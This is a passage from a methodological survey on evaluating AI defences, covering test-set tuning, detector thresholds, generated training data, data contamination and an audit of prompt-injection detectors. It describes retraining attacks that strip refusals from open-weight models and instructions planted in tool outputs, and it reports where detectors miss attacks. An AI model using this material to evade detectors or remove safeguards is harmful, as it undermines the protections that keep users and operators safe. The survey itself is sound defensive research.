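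Comparing a bias with the standard deviation between runs understates its importance, because averaging over 30 runs shrinks the random variation by a factor of about 5.5 but doesn't reduce the bias. An inflation of half a standard deviation, which is typical of the image benchmarks in this study, is then about 2.7 standard errors, easily large enough to be mistaken for a real difference.

There are also reasons to expect tuning on the test set to do more harm in work on defences. Fregonara and colleagues used a random search and note that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more. A researcher who adjusts a detector after reading its failures is using such a method, often with only a few hundred prompts. In an ordinary benchmark, the validation and test examples come from the same source, so tuning on the test set exploits only chance differences between them. In a test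 of a defence, it can also reveal information about the attacker's trigger or phrasing, as with ANP, and a larger test set does not fix that.

### Giving every defence its own search

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found a way to tune without that information in *Pick your Poison*, an early attempt to tune backdoor defences systematically. Their defender takes the small set of trusted images, chooses a trigger and plants a BadNets backdoor in the model. Because the defender knows the trigger, they can measure how well each setting removes this backdoor. A grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values, then finds the settings that leave the lowest attack success rate while reducing clean accuracy by at most two points. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran a separate search for each dataset, architecture and amount of trusted data, then kept those settings fixed across all six attacks tested.

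After this treatment, a very simple baseline did well. Fine-tuning with weight decay, which penalises large weights, beat the three other existing defences on CIFAR-10 against every attack when each defence had 5% of the training data. It left attack success rates of 6% to 13%, compared with 12% to 98% for NAD, a more elaborate method, and 16% to 100% for fine-pruning. With 1% of the data, weight decay was much weaker, leaving success rates of 64% for one attack and 45% for another, while Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method left at most 4%. A baseline's strength can depend on the amount of data as well as the tuning, which is a good reason to tune again at each amount.

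The procedure has weak points. BadNets was used for tuning and is also one of the six test attacks, though weight decay's lead was not limited to BadNets. Each result comes from a single repetition. The researchers also stopped each repair once test accuracy had fallen by two points, so the clean test images influenced the stopping point for every defence.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses automated searches to tune attacks on language models with openly released weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain such a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and some defences try to make the refusals survive retraining. The benchmark scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. For each attack and model, the search tries 40 attack configurations and keeps the highest-scoring one among those that preserve most of the model's general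 ability.

In the first round, Hossain and colleagues ran a search for the attacker but tested seven defences at the default settings from the defences' original papers. On two of the three models, four of the seven defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The defaults may have suited other conditions, since several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers.

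Hossain and colleagues addressed the objection in a second experiment on two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They weakened the attack, found its most effective form against the undefended model and searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. They then searched again for the best attack, this time against the tuned defence. Without this last step, the defence would have been tested only against the attack configuration it was tuned to resist.

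Against the weakened attack, tuning lowered Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. It lowered the TAR version's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also preserved more of the model's general ability. Against the full-strength attack, every version, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

Testing only the defaults would therefore have badly underrated Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attacker, but given the right impression of its default and tuned versions against a strong one. The search optimised the defences against the weakened attack, so other settings might hold up better against the strong one.

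### Where a detector's threshold comes from

Changing a detector's threshold can affect the results more than retraining the detector would. Researchers usually choose the threshold using the evaluation data, set it on separate harmless examples, or keep the developer's default.

Liu's audit of prompt-injection detectors used the first approach. One of its evaluation sets had 585 harmless tool outputs, so a threshold that flags at most 1% of them depends on the six highest scores. The threshold meets that limit on those outputs by construction, but on new outputs from the same source, its false-positive rate would fall between about 0.4% and 1.8% nine times in ten. Setting the threshold on the evaluation data hides this uncertainty, along with any difference between test and deployment conditions.

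A separate calibration set reveals both. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set, then measured the rate on prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. The researchers then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 real prompts and tested on 500 others. The table shows the results on one of the models, Llama-2, for MTK and GradSafe, a detector that examines the model's gradients (the adjustments that training on a prompt would make).

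| Source of the threshold | MTK: attacks caught | MTK: real prompts flagged | GradSafe: attacks caught | GradSafe: real prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts | 96.5% | 23.6% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Real users' prompts | 57.0% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 4.4% |

MTK seems far better than GradSafe when the thresholds come from curated prompts, but when they come from real prompts, GradSafe catches more attacks and raises slightly fewer false alarms. The detectors themselves are the same in both rows. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on only as many real prompts as they had used from Dolly, it still raised fewer false alarms than it had with the Dolly prompts, so the number of calibration prompts does not explain the excess.

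Even when calibration prompts come from the right source, the detection rate can depend on which ones happen to be drawn. MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% of that family at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. A slightly different draw of calibration prompts could lead to either threshold, so a paper should show detection rates over a range of thresholds around the chosen one.

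Two detectors calibrated on the same data can end up at different operating points on other data. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to emails and tables. ProtectAI-v2, an openly released detector, flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents, while a language model acting as a detector flagged 0.1%. On documents with hidden instructions that redirect the model without any harmful wording, ProtectAI-v2 missed 69.3% and the language model missed 80.5%. The language model was still better at distinguishing these attacks from harmless documents. It gave an attack a higher score than a harmless document 91% of the time, compared with 42% for ProtectAI-v2, which is worse than guessing. The language model missed more attacks because its threshold was too high for these documents, so comparing miss rates alone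 would wrongly favour ProtectAI-v2.

Default thresholds need no calibration data from the evaluator and show how a detector performs as downloaded, but they are a poor basis for ranking detectors. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared four prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples. At the default threshold of 0.5, the language model GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs, while Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, missed 64.9% and flagged 4.8%. When both ran at a 1% false-positive rate, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks and GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed more than 90% of attacks at the default. The default is only a convention. In Biswas's test, the larger version had a 1% false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.004.

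Lan and colleagues used separate data for writing prompts, calibrating scores and final testing, and fixed every deployable setting before the final test. They also report how much work a detector would have to pass to a second reviewer for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks. Because they took this figure from the test results, they label it a description of the test, not a setting that could have been chosen in advance. Other papers could easily adopt the same label.

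False-positive rates are hard to compare when some detectors have tuned thresholds and others keep their defaults. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tuned thresholds on 3,989 validation examples for the detectors they trained, but kept the defaults for those they downloaded. They therefore compare false-positive rates only within each group. For one architecture, the tuned threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training seeds, although performance on ordinary test data hardly changed. Presumably most scores lay near 0 or 1, so many thresholds worked about equally well on the validation data. Describing a threshold as "tuned on validation data" is therefore incomplete without its value.

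Using the test data to choose a threshold is sound when the aim is to show that a detector fails. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, looking for one that gave their detectors an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Even with this advantage, no detector met the target for any architecture or seed, so a threshold chosen without the test data would also have missed it on those data.

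### What counts as equal effort

Running baselines at their published defaults takes little effort, is easy to reproduce, and prevents researchers from weakening a competing method with bad settings. But the original developers chose those defaults for other datasets, models and attacks, while the new defence's settings are chosen on the current benchmark, which gives it an advantage in almost every paper. A comparison at defaults therefore shows little more than what people will get if they follow the published instructions.

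Giving each method the same number of trials corrects much of the imbalance in tuning effort, but it still searches some methods more thoroughly than others. Forty trials cover a method with one setting well, but they test only a small fraction of the 729 combinations for a method with six settings and three plausible values for each. Trial counts also tend to leave out the months that developers spent trying variants of the new defence before the official search began, which an honest count would include.

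Equal data means tuning every method on the same validation examples and, where tuning involves attacks, against the same known attacks. This protects the measurement more than an equal number of trials does, because extra trials on a separate validation set cannot bias the test score. However, one team can still tune its method more extensively than another.

Organisers could instead let the developers of each method submit their best version. This suits a search for the strongest available system, and it removes the suspicion that someone neglected a rival method. But it favours the team with the most computing power, and the organisers can't easily check what data each team looked at. If a method's developers have moved on, nobody will submit a well-tuned version of it. Plain adversarial training was in roughly this position until Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to it.

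To claim that a new method is better, researchers should first give both methods equal tuning data, since otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as one with unequal training sets. Any remaining inequality in the search should favour the baseline. If a new defence at one fixed setting beats a baseline that had 40 trials on the same validation data, tuning can't explain the lead. Reporting the baseline at its default setting as well takes one more run, and readers can compare its two scores to see how much of an apparent advance could come from tuning the old method.

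## Whether extra and generated training data count

Auxiliary data is anything a developer adds to a benchmark's own training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 labelled images. It can be real photographs or images from a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling those it learned from. Either kind can raise robust accuracy by six points or more, while changing the training method often adds only one or two.

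### Real images without labels

In 2019, two teams found that adversarial training can benefit from unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to predict a label, called a pseudo-label, for each new image. They then ran adversarial training on the combined 550,000 images as if every label were correct. The resulting model reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images.

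Many of the pictures labelled as frogs or deer showed something else. Such errors do limited harm, because the extra images mainly teach the model to keep its prediction steady when an image changes slightly, and a mislabelled photograph can still help with that. On SVHN, the set of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images and raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with the true labels. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse. With 48% of them wrong, their model still beat models trained without the extra images by 6.3 points.

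A data budget should therefore count unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, along with the data used to find them. To select relevant images, Carmon and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from a million random Tiny Images. They chose its checkpoint by its accuracy on 10,000 random images and the CIFAR-10 test set, so the test images slightly influenced the training data. Before making the selection, they also removed any image that closely resembled a test image, which protected the test from near-duplicates in the training data.

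Changing only how the extra images are selected can affect the result. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used a different classifier to select their own set of 500,000 images. This raised the robust accuracy of their largest network from 65.06% to 65.87%. The same architecture reached 57.14% without any extra images.

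The 8.7-point gap is usually used to illustrate what extra data can do, but the two models also had different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Gowal, Qin and colleagues' tests on a smaller network suggest that the length of training matters a great deal. In the table, an epoch means 50,000 image presentations, whatever the size of the training set.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Difference (points) |
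|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.6 |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.3 |

The same extra images added 3.3 points after a short run and 8.3 after a long one. Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 didn't help the model that had only CIFAR-10, so more computation alone can't explain the gain. The extra images let the other model benefit from the longer training.

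### Generated images

The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same benefit without outside images. They used DDPM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The team generated a million pictures, pseudo-labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of generated and original images.

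Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their version of EDM generates images of a requested class, so it needs no separate classifier to label them. The table compares the three studies' results on one architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

| Auxiliary data | Study | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
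| None | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | 57.14% |
| 500,000 real images | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | 65.87% |
| 1 million DDPM images | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 63.58% |
| 100 million DDPM images | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.10% |
| 1 million EDM images | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 65.54% |
| 50 million EDM images | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 70.69% |

Adding a million DDPM-generated images gave about three quarters of the gain from adding extra real images, and larger generated sets gave more than the real images did. The training recipes also differ between rows of the table, so the differences in results don't measure the exact contribution of the images.

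### RobustBench's "extra data" column

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, has a column that records whether each model used extra data. Croce and colleagues included it because extra data "gives a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. The column doesn't count generated images as extra data. In an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top two models had a tick for using extra real images, while the third had a cross even though it had trained on a million synthetic images.

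The same rule applied to the leaderboard in April 2026. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, but RobustBench marks it as using no extra data. The runner-up, a modified version of a model from the same paper, has a robust accuracy of 73.10%. The gap of 0.61 percentage points is too small to be given much weight without a confidence interval.

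Among the models marked as using no extra data, the best one with no synthetic images in its notes ranks 38th, with 58.09%, 15.6 points behind the leader. Part of that gap comes from the leader's larger network and other differences in training, but a reader who filtered the table by this column would treat the two models as having had the same data. RobustBench does state the number of synthetic images in a note under the paper's title.

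### The argument for not counting generated data

The argument for RobustBench's rule has three premises: the generator was trained only on the original training set, its samples therefore add no information, and a data budget should measure information.

The claim about what the generator saw is true of DDPM and EDM in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but not of all generated data. Wang, Pang and colleagues also worked with TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. A model trained with a million images from a generator that had seen only TinyImageNet reached 23.40%. With a million images from a generator trained on ImageNet, it reached 31.30%, although the proportion of generated images in training was also higher. The second set, though also entirely generated, includes what the generator learned from a much larger collection.

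Outside data can also enter through the pseudo-labels. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues labelled their images with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, but a developer could instead use CLIP, as CGD does, and bring in what CLIP learned from its captioned images. The quality of the labels also affects robust accuracy. When Gowal's team replaced their usual classifier, which was 95.68% accurate, with one that was 74.47% accurate, the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network fell from 60.73% to 58.15%.

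Choosing a generator can also involve extra data. Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to EDM partly because it had a better Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality. This measure relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet slightly influenced their choice. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues compared several generators, and many proportions of generated to original images, by robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. If they used those scores to make their final choices, they also used the test set for tuning. DDPM beat the next-best generator by 2.6 points, so choosing it this way probably added little bias, but choosing the proportion this way could have added some.

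The claim that samples add no information has a theorem behind it. Let P be the unknown distribution that real images come from, D the training set and S the generated samples. If a program computes S from D and random noise alone, then

I(P; D, S) = I(P; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Someone who already has D learns nothing more about P from S.

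The equation assumes a learner that can extract all the information in D, and no training program comes close to that. A list of the primes below a million adds no information to the definition of a prime, but it is very useful for factoring numbers. A generator similarly does work in advance, using computing power to turn 50,000 images into millions of plausible new ones, and the classifier can learn from these what it failed to learn from the originals.

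The equation also omits what the designers built into the generator. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues compared five generators trained on the same 50,000 images. For each generator, they drew a million samples and trained the same mid-sized network.

| Source of the generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% |
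| DDPM | 60.73% |

The Gaussian fit is a very crude image model. It records only the average of each class and how the pixels vary together, and its samples are coloured blurs. The other four models have different built-in assumptions about images, and the gain ranges from about one point to more than six. Those assumptions came from years of research on image generation, not from the 50,000 images. That research counts as general knowledge when a developer reads about it, but the finished generator is a specific borrowed model and belongs in the budget.

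The gain from the blurs is less certain than the others. At 0.93 points, it is only about 2.4 times the standard deviation of ten runs without generated images (0.39 points), and it is the best result from several mixing proportions. But every proportion of original images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, which would be surprising if the effect were due to chance alone.

The argument's remaining premise, that a budget should measure information, is wrong. A data budget is meant to help readers work out why one defence did better than another. Suppose a paper combines a new loss function with a million DDPM images and beats an older method by six points. If budgets measured information, both methods would have the same budget of 50,000 images, and a reader would credit the loss function, even though the generated images alone could account for the whole gain. The generated images also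 meet the basic test for inclusion, since the model would have been different without them.

Generated images need their own entry in a data budget because some methods in a table use them and others don't. One objection is that every flipped or cropped photograph would then count as data too, since there is no sharp line between a cropped photograph, a blend of two photographs and a generated one. A data budget doesn't need a sharp line, though, because nearly every method uses flips and crops during training, and one mention covers them all.

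Generated images should have a separate entry from outside images, because a rival defence's developers might have had no way to get outside photographs but could usually have generated images from the data they already had. A leaderboard could use one column for outside data, including any used to train the generator or labelling classifier, and another for the number of generated images.

The number of generated images alone can mislead, because how they are selected can also affect robustness. For their smaller sets, Wang, Pang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the million that a classifier scored highest within each class. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) divided six million DDPM images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained detector recognised them as synthetic. Models trained on the group that was hardest to detect were up to four points more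 robust than those trained on the easiest.

A model may not be trained on every image its developers generated. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues generated 100 million images and trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, or 100 million image presentations in total. If any of those presentations were of original images, some generated images were never used. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained their best model on each of its 50 million images about 1.6 times on average, and the version with 1 million images on each about 14 times. A paper should state how many images the developers generated, how many they kept and how many image presentations they used in training.

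### Similarity to the test images

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the large synthetic sets are much more similar to the benchmark's test images than the original training images are. Test images with the closest synthetic matches benefited most from the synthetic data. They call this an "implicit information advantage" and argue that models in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images, so benchmarks may overstate how robust the models are on new images.

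Some of this similarity is due to the size of the sets. If images vary along d independent dimensions, the distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour in a sample of n images shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). With d = 20, a sample 1,000 times larger brings the nearest neighbour about 29% closer. Adding 50 million new photographs would also bring it closer, without leaking the test set.

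A good generator should produce images that resemble unseen test images, because both are supposed to come from the same distribution. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues checked this in 2021 by finding the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 DDPM images among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The nearest neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%. A generator that had merely memorised its training set would produce images much closer to that set. Mixup's blended images were much closer to it, with a training image as the nearest neighbour in 90.34% of cases and a test image in 3.91%.

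Pan and colleagues found that a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about as much robustness as the full set. Choosing that 1% requires the test images, so this is a diagnostic experiment and not a legitimate way to train. In a set of 50 million images, even 1% is 500,000 images, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

The result has at least two possible explanations. The model may benefit from having seen close matches to the test images, or the images closest to the test set may be the most realistic, in which case they would help with any picture of a frog or a ship. The four-point advantage of convincing DDPM images makes the second explanation plausible, because that study sorted images by realism, not by closeness to the test images. An experimenter could separate the two by training on the 1% most similar to a different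 set of unseen photographs and testing on the usual images. If the model did just as well, realism would be the better explanation.

Fresh test images would also help. An experimenter could measure the gap between a model trained with generated images and one trained without them, both on the old test set and on newly collected images of the same kind. If the gap were six points on both sets, the gain would be real for images of this kind, however similar the training images were to the old test set. If the gap fell to three points on the new images, about half of the apparent gain would be specific to the old test set. Since the generator never saw either set, the most likely cause would be that researchers had chosen generators, mixing proportions and checkpoints by their scores on the old one.

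Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on related datasets, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in a similar way. Progress on the leaderboard is therefore unlikely to be mostly an artefact of one test set. This doesn't settle the question about generated data, because models trained with and without it could both improve on a new test while the gap between them shrinks. CIFAR-10.1 is also small, with about 2,000 images. If two models being compared disagreed on a fifth of them, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about two percentage points either way, so only a large inflation of the gap would be detectable.

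On present evidence, similarity to the test images justifies running these checks but is a weak reason to dismiss the gains. Pan and colleagues' call for more transparency about synthetic data is sound whichever explanation is correct.

### Separating the method from the data

When a paper introduces a new method and also uses extra data, four experiments can separate the two effects: the old and new methods, each with and without the extra data. Gowal, Qin and colleagues published this comparison for three training methods on one architecture, including MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

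| Method | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain from the data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 |

A paper that compared TRADES trained with the extra images to plain adversarial training without them would report an improvement of 8.65 points. In the grid, TRADES itself adds 1.11 points without the extra images and 1.04 with them. Almost all the rest comes from the images and the longer training and larger batches used with them. Conversely, the oldest method with the extra images beats both newer methods without them by more than six points.

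MART's advantage over plain adversarial training depends on the training data. It leads by 1.13 points on CIFAR-10 alone but trails by 0.16 with the extra images. Plain adversarial training varied by about 0.25 points from run to run. If MART varies by a similar amount, the 0.16-point deficit could easily be due to chance, but the loss of the 1.13-point lead probably isn't. A paper that tested MART only on CIFAR-10 would correctly report an advantage in that setting, but it would be wrong to expect the same benefit with more data.

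Other techniques show the same dependence. Averaging a model's weights over the course of training added 1.41 points without extra data and 0.73 with them. A likely reason is that weight averaging makes the choice of when to stop training less important. Carmon and colleagues saw no overfitting with their extra images, so the technique would have less to fix in that setting. By contrast, when Gowal, Qin and colleagues combined all their improvements, they beat the previous best model of the same size by 3.12 points without extra data and 3.27 with them. Together, these results are much better evidence for the new recipe than either would be alone.

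Both methods must receive the same extra images, not just the same number of them. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 65.54% with a million images generated by EDM, compared with 63.74% for an earlier method that used a million from DDPM, with the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs. If a paper tested a new loss function with EDM images against a baseline with DDPM images, a difference of nearly two points could come from the images alone. Selecting different images from the same collection can also matter. Gowal, Qin and colleagues' new set of 500,000 Tiny Images improved plain adversarial training by 0.71 points, about two thirds of the gain from TRADES.

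Four experiments cover only two amounts of data. Plotting robust accuracy against the amount of data shows what happens in between, and two published curves have quite different shapes.

| Extra Tiny Images | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | not tested | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 57.29% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 59.12% | 48.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 58.89% | not tested |

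Gowal, Qin and colleagues' curve rises steeply and then levels off. They describe the second half-million images as harmful, but the drop of 0.23 points is no larger than the usual variation between runs. In Uesato and colleagues' results, adding 500,000 images did worse than adding none, which they attribute to the larger set containing more pictures that don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The teams used different image selection rules, networks and training methods, so each curve applies to that combination of choices and not to Tiny Images in general. Uesato and colleagues' column also starts from TRADES rather than their own method, so its first step changes both the method and the data.

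The choice of attack also affects the curve. With 200,000 extra images, Uesato and colleagues' model was 5.07 points ahead of TRADES under a fairly weak attack, but only 0.77 points ahead under a stronger one. Every point on a curve should therefore be measured with the strongest available attack.

Each amount of data also needs its own tuning. When Carmon and colleagues added only 40,000 images, their model did worse than the baseline, and they suspected that settings chosen for 500,000 images were unsuitable for so few. But tuning makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for longer and used larger batches as they increased the number of generated images. On their smaller network, 20 million images and 2,400 epochs gave 67.31%, while 50 million images and 1,600 epochs gave 67.17%. The difference is about the size of their run-to-run variation,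 so in this range longer training made up for having fewer images. Plotting several training lengths for each amount of data would show the two effects separately, though it would take many more training runs.

If the new method's curve is above the old one's at every amount of data tested, researchers can claim an improvement that doesn't depend on a particular data budget. If the curves cross, they have to state at which amounts the new method is better. Curves also show how much data each recipe needs to reach the same score. Wang, Pang and colleagues' smaller network reached 63.35% with a million EDM images, while Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs to reach 63.38% with a network of the same size.

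## Whether publicly released data count

Whether publicly released data should count towards a defence's data budget depends on what was released and who used it. A developer might argue that the CIFAR-10 training images, or the thousands of published jailbreaks and prompt injections, need no entry because anyone can download them.

### Four kinds of released data

A benchmark's official training split is meant for training. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) labels a model fine-tuned on the training split "baseline" and one fine-tuned on the test split "cheating". Nearly every CIFAR-10 defence trains on CIFAR-10's training split, but many prompt-injection detectors are later ranked on benchmarks whose training splits they never used.

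Public test items are usually as easy to download as the training split. Few developers would train on them deliberately, but a developer who gathers prompts from dozens of collections can include test items by accident if someone has copied them into one of those collections.

Attack prompts published by other people include entries to public hacking competitions and collections on Hugging Face. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for using them because they make results comparable with earlier work and keep researchers from building their own ideas of what an attack looks like into the data. But one team can train on public prompts that another uses for testing. That paper draws part of its training pool from JailbreakBench, while *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) uses JailbreakBench's prompts as the blind test for its own detector.

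Some developers also release a new dataset along with their defence. Everyone can then use it, but the older defences in the paper's results table were finished before it existed.

### Are public data free?

The argument for excluding public data from the budget is that every team could have used it. On this view, a team that collected twenty public datasets did better work than one that collected two, and discounting its result penalises diligence.

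This is a reasonable argument about who deserves credit, but even cheap data may explain the difference in scores if the baselines did not use them. Public data are also not equally usable by everyone. Neves and colleagues found that some of their public training sets did not have permissive licences. When they retrained their detector on the rest, its F1 score fell by about 0.16. A company that sells its detector may have to accept that loss, while a university group may not have to.

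The more serious objection is that public data may resemble the test data. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) presents the detector now called PIGuard. Li and Liu trained it on 20 public datasets and some generated examples, and released the whole collection. PIGuard's average accuracy was 83.48%, against 63.81% for ProtectAI v2, which is the same size and was the best openly released rival. The table gives the results for each test.

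| Test | ProtectAI v2 | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words (NotInject) | 56.64% | 87.32% |
| Other harmless prompts (PINT and WildGuard) | 86.20% | 85.74% |
| Injections from PINT | 88.53% | 86.43% |
| Injections from BIPIA | 8.67% | 68.34% |

PIGuard is slightly behind on two rows, and its whole lead comes from the other two, NotInject and BIPIA. Its training data resembled both. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, and PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA's official training split. Li and Liu made NotInject themselves by asking GPT-4o-mini for harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". They used the same model and prompt to make part of PIGuard's training data, although they found the words for it in a different way.

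None of this was improper, since Li and Liu list the BIPIA inputs in an appendix and training on a training split is normal. But the 19.7-point lead is mostly evidence that PIGuard does well on the kinds of input it trained on. Papers should therefore count public data in the budget, and report both their size and how closely they resemble the test data.

### An audit of fifteen detectors

Liu examined whether benchmark scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent, and whether training data explain the scores. The study tested fifteen detectors and two general-purpose language models acting as judges on AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

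Such a test needs reliable labels for what is harmless and what is injected. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls with no attack and no language model, so every output was necessarily harmless. Liu then placed an attack everywhere an outsider could write text and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean output of the same call, and as harmless otherwise. This produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

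Liu had first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack's text. AgentDojo reformats text that runs over several lines, so the search missed every output carrying one of the attacks and labelled them all harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench has no built-in place for an attack. Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, another public attack collection, to the product names that a marketplace seller could write, and labelled the outputs in the same way. The table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

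| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.01 (identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0). Even between the two agent benchmarks, τ was only 0.28. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some of those outputs scored so high that a threshold high enough to pass them let nearly every attack through.

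Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough about their training data for an audit. Liu searched PIGuard's training set for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found matches for 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in BIPIA's training half, but none for the attacks in its test half. Liu also found matches for 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

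PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the test half, though it had seen none of those attack strings. It caught 97.9% when both halves were included. Having seen the strings made little difference because the unseen ones came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. An overlap check limited to the test attacks would have found none, even though PIGuard benefited from its familiarity with the benchmark.

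InjecAgent tests the reverse situation, in which the attack strings are familiar but the setting is new. PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool's output. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not, so overlap in attack strings alone gave it no visible advantage.

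That comparison is less precise than it looks. If Liu used all 62 attacks about equally often, the nine unseen ones account for only about 85 outputs, and with so few attacks, they may happen to be easier to spot. A benefit of several points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not one close to the 93-point gap between PIGuard's scores on BIPIA and AgentDojo.

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this conclusion well. Liu searched five training sources and found no attacks from the benchmarks, but those sources contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron fits less well. It also trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2, which does not advertise such training, caught 69.4%. With only two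 detectors audited, the conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. Kale and Vishwanath provide better evidence from an experiment in which changing only a probe's training examples steeply reduced its false-positive rates.

### What a text search can miss

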